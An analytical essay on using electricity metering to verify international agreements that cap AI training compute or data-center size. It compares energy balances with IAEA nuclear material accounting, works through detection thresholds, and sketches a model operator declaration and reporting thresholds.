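# Electricity Consumption as a Measure of AI Computing in International Agreements

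## Power, energy and computing: what an inspector wants to know

Researchers have proposed electricity metering as one of several methods for checking an international agreement on artificial intelligence. No such agreement is in force. The proposals usually cap either the amount of computing used to train one AI model or the size of the data centers (buildings full of networked computers) where the training happens. A state that signs would want to know that its rivals keep to the cap. The party that runs a data center is the *operator*. The party that checks it, whether an international inspectorate or another state, is the *verifier*. The verifier checks a *declaration*, a formal statement by the operator or its government of what it has and does.

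Computing leaves few traces outside the building, but every computer needs electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, call power the physical signal most directly linked to computation. Every operation uses some energy, so the total energy used limits how much computing can be done. Counters inside a chip report through hardware and software that the operator controls, so a cheating operator can tamper with them. A meter on the power cable is separate from those systems, and at most data centers a utility company has already installed one for billing.

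### Two ways to break a limit

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name two violations that a verifier has to detect. One is unauthorised training, such as a training run that uses more computing than agreed. The other is an unauthorised data center, which either was never declared or has grown larger than the agreement permits.

An inspector using power readings has a different task at known and unknown sites. At a known site, the inspector can check whether the declared work explains the reading. An undeclared site has to be found before anyone can meter it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the problem in much the same way, into locating AI computers and then showing that the located ones are not doing a large training run. It also warns that the two tasks can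 overlap. A state could split one forbidden run among many modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors can't assume that a small site is harmless.

Until the 1990s, a state under the comprehensive safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) declared its nuclear material and the facilities that held it, and inspectors checked its records against the material. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had committed both kinds of violation, running secret experiments at Tuwaitha, a research center they visited regularly, and building enrichment plants elsewhere that it never declared. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it also declares things that contain no nuclear material, such as fuel-cycle research, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and the use of every building on a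 nuclear site. Inspectors may visit at short notice and take swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium. Choosing what states should declare is harder for AI, because hospitals and steelworks routinely buy transformers, chillers and backup generators, whereas few legitimate factories use centrifuge rotors. An AI agreement would still have to specify which facts about a site's chips, power supply or energy use a state must declare, so that inspectors have something to compare meter readings with.

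### The quantities

*Power* is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. *Energy* is power added up over time, measured in watt-hours or joules. A machine that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. A cap on the size of a data center is naturally a cap on power, while a cap on a training run is closer to a cap on energy, because training on half the machines for twice as long takes half the power but about the same energy.

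Computing has the same pair of quantities. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), training a leading model now takes around 10^26 FLOP, which would take everyone on Earth about 400 million years at one calculation a second each. Kimpson and colleagues note that a 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required reports on models whose training used more than 10^26 operations.

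The chips that do this work are called *accelerators*. The best-documented is NVIDIA's H100, which has a maximum power of 700 watts according to its datasheet. Accelerators also need ordinary processors, memory, storage and network switches, and the total power of all this equipment, including the accelerators, is the *IT load*. Cooling and electrical losses add to the facility's energy use. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by its IT load, so a facility with a PUE of 1.2 uses 20% more energy than its IT equipment alone.

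*AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) includes an example that shows how easily these numbers can mislead. A cluster of 20,480 H100s, each needing 1,389 watts including its share of the other IT equipment, has an installed IT capacity of 28.4 megawatts (MW). Computers rarely run at full power around the clock, so the example assumes an average draw of 80% of that capacity, or about 22.8 MW. With a PUE of 1.25, the site draws an average of 28.4 MW from the grid, or 249,185 megawatt-hours a year. The average grid draw equals the installed IT capacity only because 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. A verifier who compared the two figures without checking what each one covers would wrongly conclude that every machine was running at full power, when the average was 80% of that.

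Installed capacity can overstate consumption even under full load. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server rated at 10.2 kW drew at most 8.4 kW while a test program kept its chips as busy as possible.

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak computing rate that a workload achieves. It differs from the 80% in the example above, which is a share of power. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory can still draw a lot of power at 40% utilisation.

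### A reference accelerator

A standard machine makes it possible to compare one site or limit with another. The H100 is no longer new, but it is the obvious candidate because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, already measures whole data centers in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100.

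The datasheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic, and the ordinary "dense" rate is half as high, about 989 teraFLOP/s.

Patel and colleagues estimate the IT load at 1,389 watts per chip, made up of 700 for the chip itself, 575 for its share of the server, and the rest for storage, management machines and network switches. For the PUE, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes 1.2 at peak load for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page cites actual averages of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in the United States in 2023 and 1.43 for all American data centers.

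The least certain value is the 40% utilisation, a round figure assumed for a well-run training job. It is in line with the 38 to 43% that Meta reported in 2024 for training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. Better software could raise utilisation without changing anything on the electrical side.

| Quantity | Reference accelerator |
|---|---|
| Peak rate (dense bf16) | 989 teraFLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 40% |
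| Rate achieved | about 396 teraFLOP/s |
| IT load | about 1.4 kW |
| PUE | 1.2 |
| Power at the site meter | about 1.7 kW |
| Energy at the site meter in a day | about 40 kWh |

One accelerator, together with its share of the facility's other equipment, draws 1.7 kW, of which the chip accounts for only 0.7 kW. That is more electricity than an average American household uses, which Ostrovsky puts at around 29 kWh a day. The chip's share is similar in newer equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a facility running NVIDIA's later GB200 systems draws 2.44 watts at peak for every watt in the accelerators. On the reference values, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 accelerators for about 29 days and use about 117 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at the meter.

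These values favour the operator. If real servers draw less than their rated power, as the measured one did, a given amount of energy supports more computing than the table implies, and more efficient chips increase that amount further. A verifier who applied the reference figures to a building full of 2026 hardware would probably underestimate how much computing had been done there.

### The 2024 proposal

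Wasil and colleagues briefly describe how a state could measure the total energy that reaches a data center, convert it into an approximate number of FLOP, and compare the result with what an agreement allows. They class this as a "national technical means", a method that a state can use without the other side's permission, and suggest that the data could come from espionage against the power grid or from devices that measure activity on it. Under a treaty, states could instead agree to declare their data centers and hand over the readings. The verifier would then not need to obtain the readings covertly, but it would have to trust the ones it was given.

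The paper cautions that coarse measurements "may only be capable of detecting large-scale violations" and calls for more research on converting energy into FLOP. It adds that detecting smaller violations and unauthorised training runs might require more precise monitoring. Coarse measurements are therefore better suited to detecting a data center that is far too big than a forbidden run inside a permitted one. The paper does not say how large a violation must be for them to detect it.

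The precedent offered for this approach is that economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high. Such a comparison can suggest an error but cannot locate it. The approach also relies on a "direct relationship" between energy and computing, which seems too strong a claim. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data are stored, all of which the operator chooses.

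### Why not just count the chips?

Many people who work on verification would rather track chips than electricity. Scher and Thiergart argue that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, that they come from a narrow supply chain, and that hidden data centers may be hard to find. This approach means tracking chips continuously from the factory onward. It seems right for finding out what chips a state owns.

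A chip count shows only how many chips could run. Power readings add evidence that the chips are running, and for how long. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 reference accelerators and states that half of them are switched off. An inspector would count 20,000 chips whether or not that is true. But 20,000 busy accelerators draw about 33 MW at the site meter and 10,000 draw about 17 MW, so a month of readings near 33 MW would be very hard to reconcile with the declaration.

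Energy readings fit into what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Energy readings can test the claim that chips were idle during certain hours. They are much weaker evidence of what the busy chips were doing, and Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to classify AI work by its power consumption if a state were trying to disguise it.

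### The scale in 2026

Estimates of worldwide electricity use by data centers are uncertain. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* gives about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2024, some 1.5% of the world's electricity. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency (the IEA, unrelated to the nuclear IAEA) reports 17% growth in 2025, which would bring the total to about 485 TWh. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, cites a study by the International Data Center Authority that gives the same growth rate but a share of nearly 2%, with 256 TWh used in the United States and 74.4 TWh in China. Yet the Statistical Review of World Energy puts the 2025 total at nearly 788 TWh, according to Bayern Innovativ's *What impact does AI have on electricity consumption?* (2026). The gap between 485 and 788 TWh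 is enough electricity for about 2,600 training runs of 10^26 FLOP on the reference accelerator. These statistics are therefore too imprecise to reveal a single run, so inspectors have to check site by site.

The largest AI site that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 was the campus in New Carlisle that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The New Carlisle figure is an outside estimate of capacity rather than consumption. Epoch AI expects such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which here means between 740 and 1,450 MW. A meter would be far more accurate. If the campus held only reference accelerators, it would have room for about 750,000, which together could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly four days, so a monthly electricity bill would be too coarse a measure there.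 One of Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip sites, by contrast, would draw only about 8 MW.

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. If both trends hold, computing per megawatt will grow by around 40% a year, though Epoch AI's longer-run trend for chip efficiency is slower, at 26% a year. A treaty limit in megawatts would therefore allow more computing each year unless the parties kept revising it.

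Even a very large data center can grow largely unnoticed by the wider public, as Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* shows with QTS Richmond, a Virginia campus with 921 MW of capacity in 16 buildings. The owner does not disclose its tenants, so Cleanview had to read 774 local permits to establish that the main ones were Meta, linked to five of the buildings, and Microsoft, linked to four.

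## How far electricity can be accounted for like nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors audit a plant by taking the stock at the last count, adding what has arrived, subtracting what has left, and comparing the result with a new count. Proposals for electricity metering apply this method to data centers, with megawatt-hours in place of kilograms. The method works well for electricity but much less well for computing, which is what a treaty would limit.

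### The nuclear balance

The gap between the expected stock and the measured stock is called *material unaccounted for* (MUF). The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives a formula for it, which in plain words is:

MUF = (beginning inventory + receipts − shipments) − ending inventory

Receipts include material produced on the site, and shipments include waste the operator has measured and discarded. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. It should then hold 400 kg. If the operator measures everything in the plant and finds 394 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg.

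Those 6 kg may still be in the building. The glossary distinguishes items, such as fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powders and liquids. Inspectors can count items, so the MUF for a store of fuel assemblies should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Bulk material has to be weighed and sampled, every measurement has an error, and some of the material sticks to pipes and filters, so inspectors expect some MUF at a plant that handles powder or liquid. A cheating operator can take amounts small enough to pass for measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF.

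Inspectors judge a MUF against the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235.

The *timeliness goal* is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, which ranges from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. Where accounting has to give a high chance of detection, the IAEA aims for 90% and usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

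### The energy balance

A data center has a balance of its own, which compares all the energy that enters the site with all the energy used, stored or exported there. For any period:

grid import + on-site generation − export − change in storage = IT load + cooling + losses

Each term is an amount of energy over the period. The change in storage comes mostly from batteries charging and discharging. On-site generation must appear on the left because it can power servers without passing through the utility's meter. Wasil and colleagues list putting a data center inside a power plant as one way to evade energy monitoring.

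Suppose a site imports 70 GWh in a 30-day month, generates 2 GWh, exports nothing, and ends the month with 0.1 GWh more in its batteries than at the start. It has used 71.9 GWh. Meters inside the site record 58 GWh for the IT equipment and 10.5 GWh for cooling, and engineers estimate 2.4 GWh of losses in transformers and cables. These total 70.9 GWh, so 1 GWh is unaccounted for. Either an unmetered hall with about 830 reference accelerators or a faulty meter on the cooling plant would explain the gap.

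Losses are the least reliable term in this sum. If an operator calculates them by subtracting everything else from the total, the figures will always add up, whatever equipment is in the building, so the verifier needs a separate estimate, for instance from the rated efficiency of each transformer. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with material stuck in pipes, which operators mostly estimate from models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements.

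An operator can violate the agreement even if its energy figures are accurate and the balance closes. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the account because it is no longer in the plant, but a forbidden training run on declared servers leaves no gap, because its electricity enters through the declared meter, powers the declared machines and leaves as heat through the declared cooling system. The energy balance can reveal a hidden hall or an unreported cable. To find a hidden training run, the verifier has to convert the energy used by the IT load into operations and compare the result with the computing that the operator declared.

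Estimating FLOP from megawatt-hours has a close precedent in reactor safeguards. Under comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA calls undeclared production at a declared facility "misuse", for example when an operator secretly puts extra uranium into a reactor to make plutonium. The IAEA expects a reactor's records to include the total heat produced over a period, because that figure helps to determine how much plutonium the reactor has made.

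Estimates of the plutonium in spent reactor fuel can be inaccurate. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts that Japan admitted in 2003 that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than estimates for the incoming fuel implied. The gap was nearly 3% of the total, or about 25 significant quantities. Japan later attributed 147 kg of it to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, partly attribute such gaps to poor reactor calculations, and report that studies of the Tokai data found a different bias for each type of reactor. Inspectors learned of these biases because the reprocessing plant dissolved the fuel and measured its plutonium. No later stage in AI development measures the operations that went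 into a model, so an error in converting energy to FLOP could go uncorrected indefinitely.

### The comparison, property by property

| Property | Nuclear material | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Nearly complete, apart from production in reactors and radioactive decay | Complete for energy, absent for operations per joule |
| Independent measurement | Shipper and receiver each measure a transfer | Seller and buyer can each meter the supply |
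| A stock to re-measure | Yes, at a cost | Almost none |
| Identity | Element and isotopes, which a sample reveals | None |
| Natural threshold of concern | 8 kg of plutonium, derived from what a weapon needs | None, so the parties would have to choose one |

Energy is better conserved than plutonium, which decays into other elements. Of the 206 kg missing at Tokai, Japan attributed 29 kg to decay into americium. Electricity has no equivalent loss that a meter would miss. Running servers must get their power through a cable or from a generator, and no software can change that. But a treaty would limit computing operations, and the number of operations per joule depends partly on the operator's choices.

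Electricity looks most like nuclear material when it comes to independent measurement. The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York, which recovered plutonium and uranium from spent fuel for commercial customers. Power companies that sent fuel there usually hired agents to watch the important measurements, because the contract settlement depended on them. According to Ehinger and Johnson, IAEA inspectors later based their own procedures on what these agents did. Electricity billing also gives both sides a reason to check the measurements, because a meter error costs either the customer or the utility money.

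A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, shows how a second set of figures can reveal a loss. A broken pipe released about 83 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and several of the safety instruments were malfunctioning. Lyman credits the plant's accountants with the first warning, in March 2005, when the plutonium measured on arrival fell unexpectedly short of the shippers' figures. By then the pipe had been leaking for about eight months. The comparison worked because nobody was trying to hide the loss, whereas a state that controls both the utility and the data center can make the two sets of readings agree.

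The most serious difference is that electricity, unlike nuclear material, cannot be measured again after it has been used. When an accounting result is ambiguous, the IAEA commonly responds by taking the physical inventory again, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe as slow and costly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Lyman gives the example of a plant making plutonium fuel in Tokaimura, Japan, which had a MUF of about 69 kg by 1994. Powder had collected in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, and the instrument that measured it there had an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator resisted until the dispute became public, then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing them, and reported in November 1996 that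 the MUF was below 10 kg. The question could still be settled because the material had stayed in the plant.

Inspectors could not settle a dispute about last month's electricity in that way, because servers turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, which leaves with the cooling air or water. IAEA rules allow safeguards to end on nuclear material once it has been consumed, and under that rule electricity would drop out of the account as soon as anyone used it. An inspector who doubts an old reading can test the meter, look for other copies of the data or count the chips. Water bills might offer a rough check at sites with evaporative cooling, for which Baker and colleagues quote 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt-hour. That range is far too wide to correct a meter reading, and some cooling systems use no water. A verifier therefore needs continuous readings and a duplicate record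 from the start.

A laboratory can also tell from a small sample which element it contains and in what mix of isotopes. At Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan, Ehinger and Johnson say that the operator should also declare which other elements to expect in the waste, so that inspectors can sample for them and confirm that the plant is running as declared. Electricity can't be identified this way, because a kilowatt-hour that trained a model is no different from one that heated an office. Nuclear material isn't perfectly traceable either, and the IAEA lists borrowing material from another plant during an inspection among the known ways to hide a theft. But the borrowed material is still plutonium, while electricity that was metered correctly may not have been used for AI at all.

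The 8 kg threshold for plutonium is disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier report by the NRDC, an American environmental group, which argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight. That would put plutonium at around 1 kg. But the dispute is about how much material a bomb needs, which is a question with a physical answer. Baker and colleagues decline to give an exact figure for large-scale computing because they know of no amount that is especially significant. A slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and slightly less computing tends to produce a slightly weaker model. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in the revoked American order was a regulatory choice, as a treaty limit would be.

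Because electricity accounting has no natural threshold, it also has no natural deadline for detection. A state that diverts plutonium still has to make it into a weapon, and the IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long that takes. A training run leaves no such delay, because the owner can copy and use the finished model at once. The largest sites could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within days, so a verifier that met a one-month goal, which is strict by nuclear standards, could still learn of the run only after it was over.

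### What a small error hides

Suppose a site draws a steady 1 gigawatt (GW) and its meter is wrong by 0.2%, or 2 MW. At about 1.7 kW each, about 1,200 reference accelerators could run on 2 MW, out of the 600,000 that the whole site could run. In a year, those 1,200 could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 15% of a run of 10^26 FLOP.

An error of 0.2% is small by nuclear standards. The IAEA publishes the relative error it expects when an operator closes a material balance, and the lowest figure on its list is 0.2%, for uranium enrichment plants. The figure is 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for stored scrap and 25% for stored waste.

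At a large reprocessing plant, a 1% error can amount to a lot of plutonium. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, though APLN's *Rokkasho Redux* reports that utilities had still not managed to start the plant. At that capacity, about 8 tonnes of plutonium would pass through it each year, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission. An error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

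The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Lyman cites a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which used the IAEA's formula of the time:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

The factor of 3.29 comes from the accepted rates of false alarms and missed thefts. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, measurement error alone will trigger it 5% of the time. For a real loss to trigger it 95% of the time, the loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of 3.29. For Rokkasho, with one inventory a year, Miller calculated that the smallest loss detectable at these rates was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA once had a relaxed accounting goal based on this formula but later stopped using it. Lyman suspects that dropping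 the goal may have served to hide how poor the results were.

For the 1 GW site, the same formula with 0.2% as one standard deviation gives a smallest detectable discrepancy of about 6.6 MW, or roughly 3,900 reference accelerators. Over a year, that is 58 GWh, about half the energy of a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the treaty limit were 10^26 FLOP, accounting at the data center would be far more sensitive relative to the limit than at Rokkasho, where the smallest detectable loss is 30 times the threshold.

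That result is optimistic for the data center, because it counts only the error of a single meter. The verifier compares the reading with an estimate of what the declared work should have consumed, and the estimate has an error too. An error of only 1% in the estimate is 10 MW, enough to power about 6,000 accelerators, and improving the meter would barely help. The meter's own error may also not average out, since a meter that reads 0.2% low every month is still 0.2% low at the end of the year.

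The same percentage error also hides more material at a larger plant. The pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% error there was 3 kg, well below a significant quantity. Rokkasho would handle more than 25 times as much plutonium, so a 1% error there would be many times a significant quantity. Because data centers are growing quickly, a fixed limit on computing would run into the same problem. At a 10 GW site, an error of 0.2% would hide 12,000 reference accelerators.

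### What inspectors add to the accounts

Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone had always recognised that measurements alone could not reliably detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a plant the size of Rokkasho. The IAEA treats accounting as the measure of "fundamental importance" and supplements it with containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, seals and other barriers that restrict where material can go, and surveillance mostly means cameras. At Rokkasho the inspectorates installed about 70 camera systems and more than 50 systems for measuring and monitoring. They also set up an on-site laboratory and planned to check the material in process about every ten days.

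Checking the design took a great deal of work. The IAEA judged slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels to be relevant and took part in calibrating them, watching three full calibrations of the most important ones. Inspectors traced critical pipes, re-checked a random selection of the rooms just before builders closed them for good, and recorded the layout with a laser scanner so they could look for changes later. During commissioning, someone noticed a problem in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel. Sheaths around the measuring tubes were trapping air and distorting the readings, and the operator had to cut them away at great cost.

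Cameras and design checks test whether the plant is running as the operator declared, while the balance in effect tests whether any material is missing. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission paper proposed such checks on operation as an extra assurance, because the plant's throughput is so high that the measurement error of even the best instruments would be large enough to hide a significant quantity.

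At a data center, inspectors could trace every power cable into the site, compare the switchgear with the drawings, seal unused connections and put cameras where someone might add a new one. That would give them good reason to believe that the meters cover all the electricity. They would learn little about what the servers are computing, since a forbidden run needs no new cable. The work is also far easier before a building is full of equipment, and Ehinger and Johnson's main lesson from four decades of reprocessing plants is to involve inspectors from the earliest stage of design. It is too late to do that at many of the data centers a treaty would cover, because they are already running.

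### Electricity against other things to account for

Electricity is one of the resources that AI development uses up or depends on. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues compare six of these resources as candidates for accounting, but they don't compare any of them with nuclear material. They consider how specialised each resource is to large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. Specialisation matters because inspectors of a specialised resource have less need to look into unrelated activities.

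| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Chips do best because they are the only resource that rates well on both footprint and specialisation. Electricity matches them on footprint, since large amounts of it require power plants, but it is specialised only in some cases. A large AI data center is conspicuous because it uses an unusual amount of power for its size and often has its own substation or a power plant next door. Spreading the same chips over many sites would remove these signs. Baker and colleagues add that moving electricity takes less infrastructure than generating it, so inspectors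 may struggle to trace a power plant's output to all of its users.

The ranking seems right, and it fits the IAEA's distinction between items and bulk material. Chips are items, so an inspector can recount them, and a register of them should match the count exactly. Electricity is like a bulk material that disappears when used, so its account will always contain some error, and nobody can go back and measure the used electricity again.

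Baker and colleagues still include power meters in compute accounting, as one of several off-chip sensors. The verifier reruns samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and checks that all the declared work adds up to the total estimated from the sensor readings. They warn that a small fraction of all AI computing could fall within the margin of error, especially with off-chip sensors. They also list the modelling needed to predict a workload's power draw among the unsolved research problems.

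## What to declare, and what is already reported

An inspector can only check a meter reading against what the operator has declared, such as how many accelerators it has and how many cables enter the site. Several laws already require data centers to report some of the information a verifier would need, but mostly for statistics or for sharing grid costs.

### A model declaration

Suppose an operator runs a campus with 20,000 reference accelerators. Its declaration for April might look like this, with invented figures.

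| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Site and grid connections | Four buildings; two cables from one substation, each with a numbered utility meter |
| Contracted capacity | 50 MW |
| Installed IT capacity | 28 MW |
| Electricity from the grid | 720 hourly readings, totalling 21.6 GWh |
| Electricity used by IT equipment | 720 hourly readings, totalling 18 GWh |
| On-site generation and storage | 14 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, run only for tests; batteries holding 10 MWh |
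| Accelerators | 20,000 H100s, listed by building |
| Tenants | Company A in three buildings, Company B in one |
| Planned expansion | 9,000 more H100s by next March |

The grid connections come first because an energy balance is unreliable if it misses a cable. The verifier can compare the list with the utility's network maps and then inspect the switchgear. Knowing the connections also helps with enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that when all the chips are in monitored facilities, the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. The paper treats a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt.

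Contracted capacity is the most power that the utility has agreed to supply. The 20,000 accelerators need about 34 MW at the site meter, which leaves 16 MW spare, enough for nearly 10,000 more. The 9,000 new accelerators in the last line of the table would take about 15 MW of that, which explains the spare capacity. Without that line, the verifier would have a good reason to ask what the spare capacity was for.

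The declaration separates IT energy from total energy because accelerators are part of the IT load. Dividing the total of 21.6 GWh by the IT figure of 18 GWh gives a PUE of 1.2. If the total rose to 23.4 GWh in a similar month while the IT figure stayed the same, the PUE would be 1.3 and the site would be using an extra 2.5 MW on average. Either a failing chiller or about 1,500 accelerators connected outside the IT meters could explain the increase.

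The generators in the example add up to 35 MW, enough to run the whole campus without the grid, so an operator has to declare how much electricity the generators produced as well as how many there are. On-site generation will probably become more common in the United States. In a letter to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, Senator Warren's office notes that seven technology companies pledged in March 2026 to "build, bring, or buy" the generation that their new demand requires.

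The type of accelerator matters because newer chips do more computing with the same energy. A count by building lets inspectors check one building at a time, and serial numbers would let them match the declaration to a register of chips.

When a landlord rents out halls, the tenant should sign for the equipment and the landlord for the electricity. The landlord knows how much power each tenant draws but may not know which chips the tenant has installed, and usually doesn't know what they are computing. If only the landlord signs, the accelerator line may be a guess. Naming the tenants would also spare the verifier a search through hundreds of local permits, like the one Cleanview needed in Virginia.

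Declaring planned expansion gives inspectors a chance to see a building before it fills up. American regulators want to know about plans because developers reserve power for projects they may never build. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Department of Energy made a rare filing in October with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity. The department argued that continuously tracking whether projects enter service, shrink or fall through would help charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible. A verifier could use the same record to spot a project that an operator had reported as cancelled but whose power demand kept growing.

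### Power monitoring in the proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five of the proposals include monitoring of power consumption: a paper by Wasil and colleagues, a paper by Scher and Thiergart, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The three that don't are a proposal by Baker and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

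That count is easy to misread because Koopmanschap and Barten list power monitoring only as a way of finding hidden facilities. An analyst would search utility records for customers with a high, flat load day and night, which they note requires the utility's cooperation. They list measurements at known sites separately, under "off-chip verification mechanisms", which covers sensors on power and network cables. Four proposals have an entry there, including the one by Baker and colleagues. Six of the eight proposals therefore use electricity readings in some way.

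The comparison has no category for declaring electricity use. The closest is "compute usage reporting", which appears in five of the eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, so the accelerator line of the model declaration has much wider support than the energy lines. This fits the view that chips are better to count. It also means that drafters of an agreement will have to write the energy part largely from scratch.

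Electricity meters are especially well suited to checking one rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if verification can't give enough assurance about a group of chips, the treaty would require the operator to switch them off and let the verifier check continuously that they stay off. A hall that is supposed to be off should draw almost no power, so an inspector could notice a 5 MW draw without knowing how to convert energy into FLOP. Meter readings are harder to interpret when servers are idle but still running.

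### How small a site should have to declare

Some proposals limit computing speed, which can be converted into power using the reference accelerator. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s. About 100 reference accelerators reach that speed at peak rate, drawing 0.17 MW at the site meter. Aguirre's licensing limit is ten times higher, at about 1.7 MW. The two proposals' outright bans start at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 17 and 170 MW. Scher and colleagues are far stricter and would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 22 American households.

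Reporting laws set their thresholds in megawatts. The table shows what a site just below each of three common thresholds could compute with the reference accelerator, if the threshold refers to IT load. The last column uses 10^24 FLOP because Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above that size.

| Threshold (IT load) | Reference accelerators | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
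|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | about 700 | 11 years | 41 days |
| 10 MW | about 7,000 | 13 months | 4 days |
| 50 MW | about 36,000 | 12 weeks | 20 hours |

A threshold of 50 MW is too high for an agreement that limits runs to 10^26 FLOP, because a site just below it could reach that limit in about three months without having to declare anything. With a 10 MW threshold, an undeclared site would need more than a year on these chips, though less on newer ones. A 1 MW threshold would remove the concern about a single site under that limit, but not under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

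Lower thresholds bring in many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, since it misses some company-owned sites and Chinese ones. An inspectorate could plausibly visit several hundred sites a year, but not 30,000.

One answer is to require declarations from more sites than are likely to be inspected. Every site above 1 MW could file a basic declaration, while those above 10 MW would also supply hourly readings and expect inspections. The lower tier matters because sites below about 10 MW are the hardest to find from outside. An operator that fails to declare a site in this tier would be breaking a rule, even if it can show that nothing forbidden happened there.

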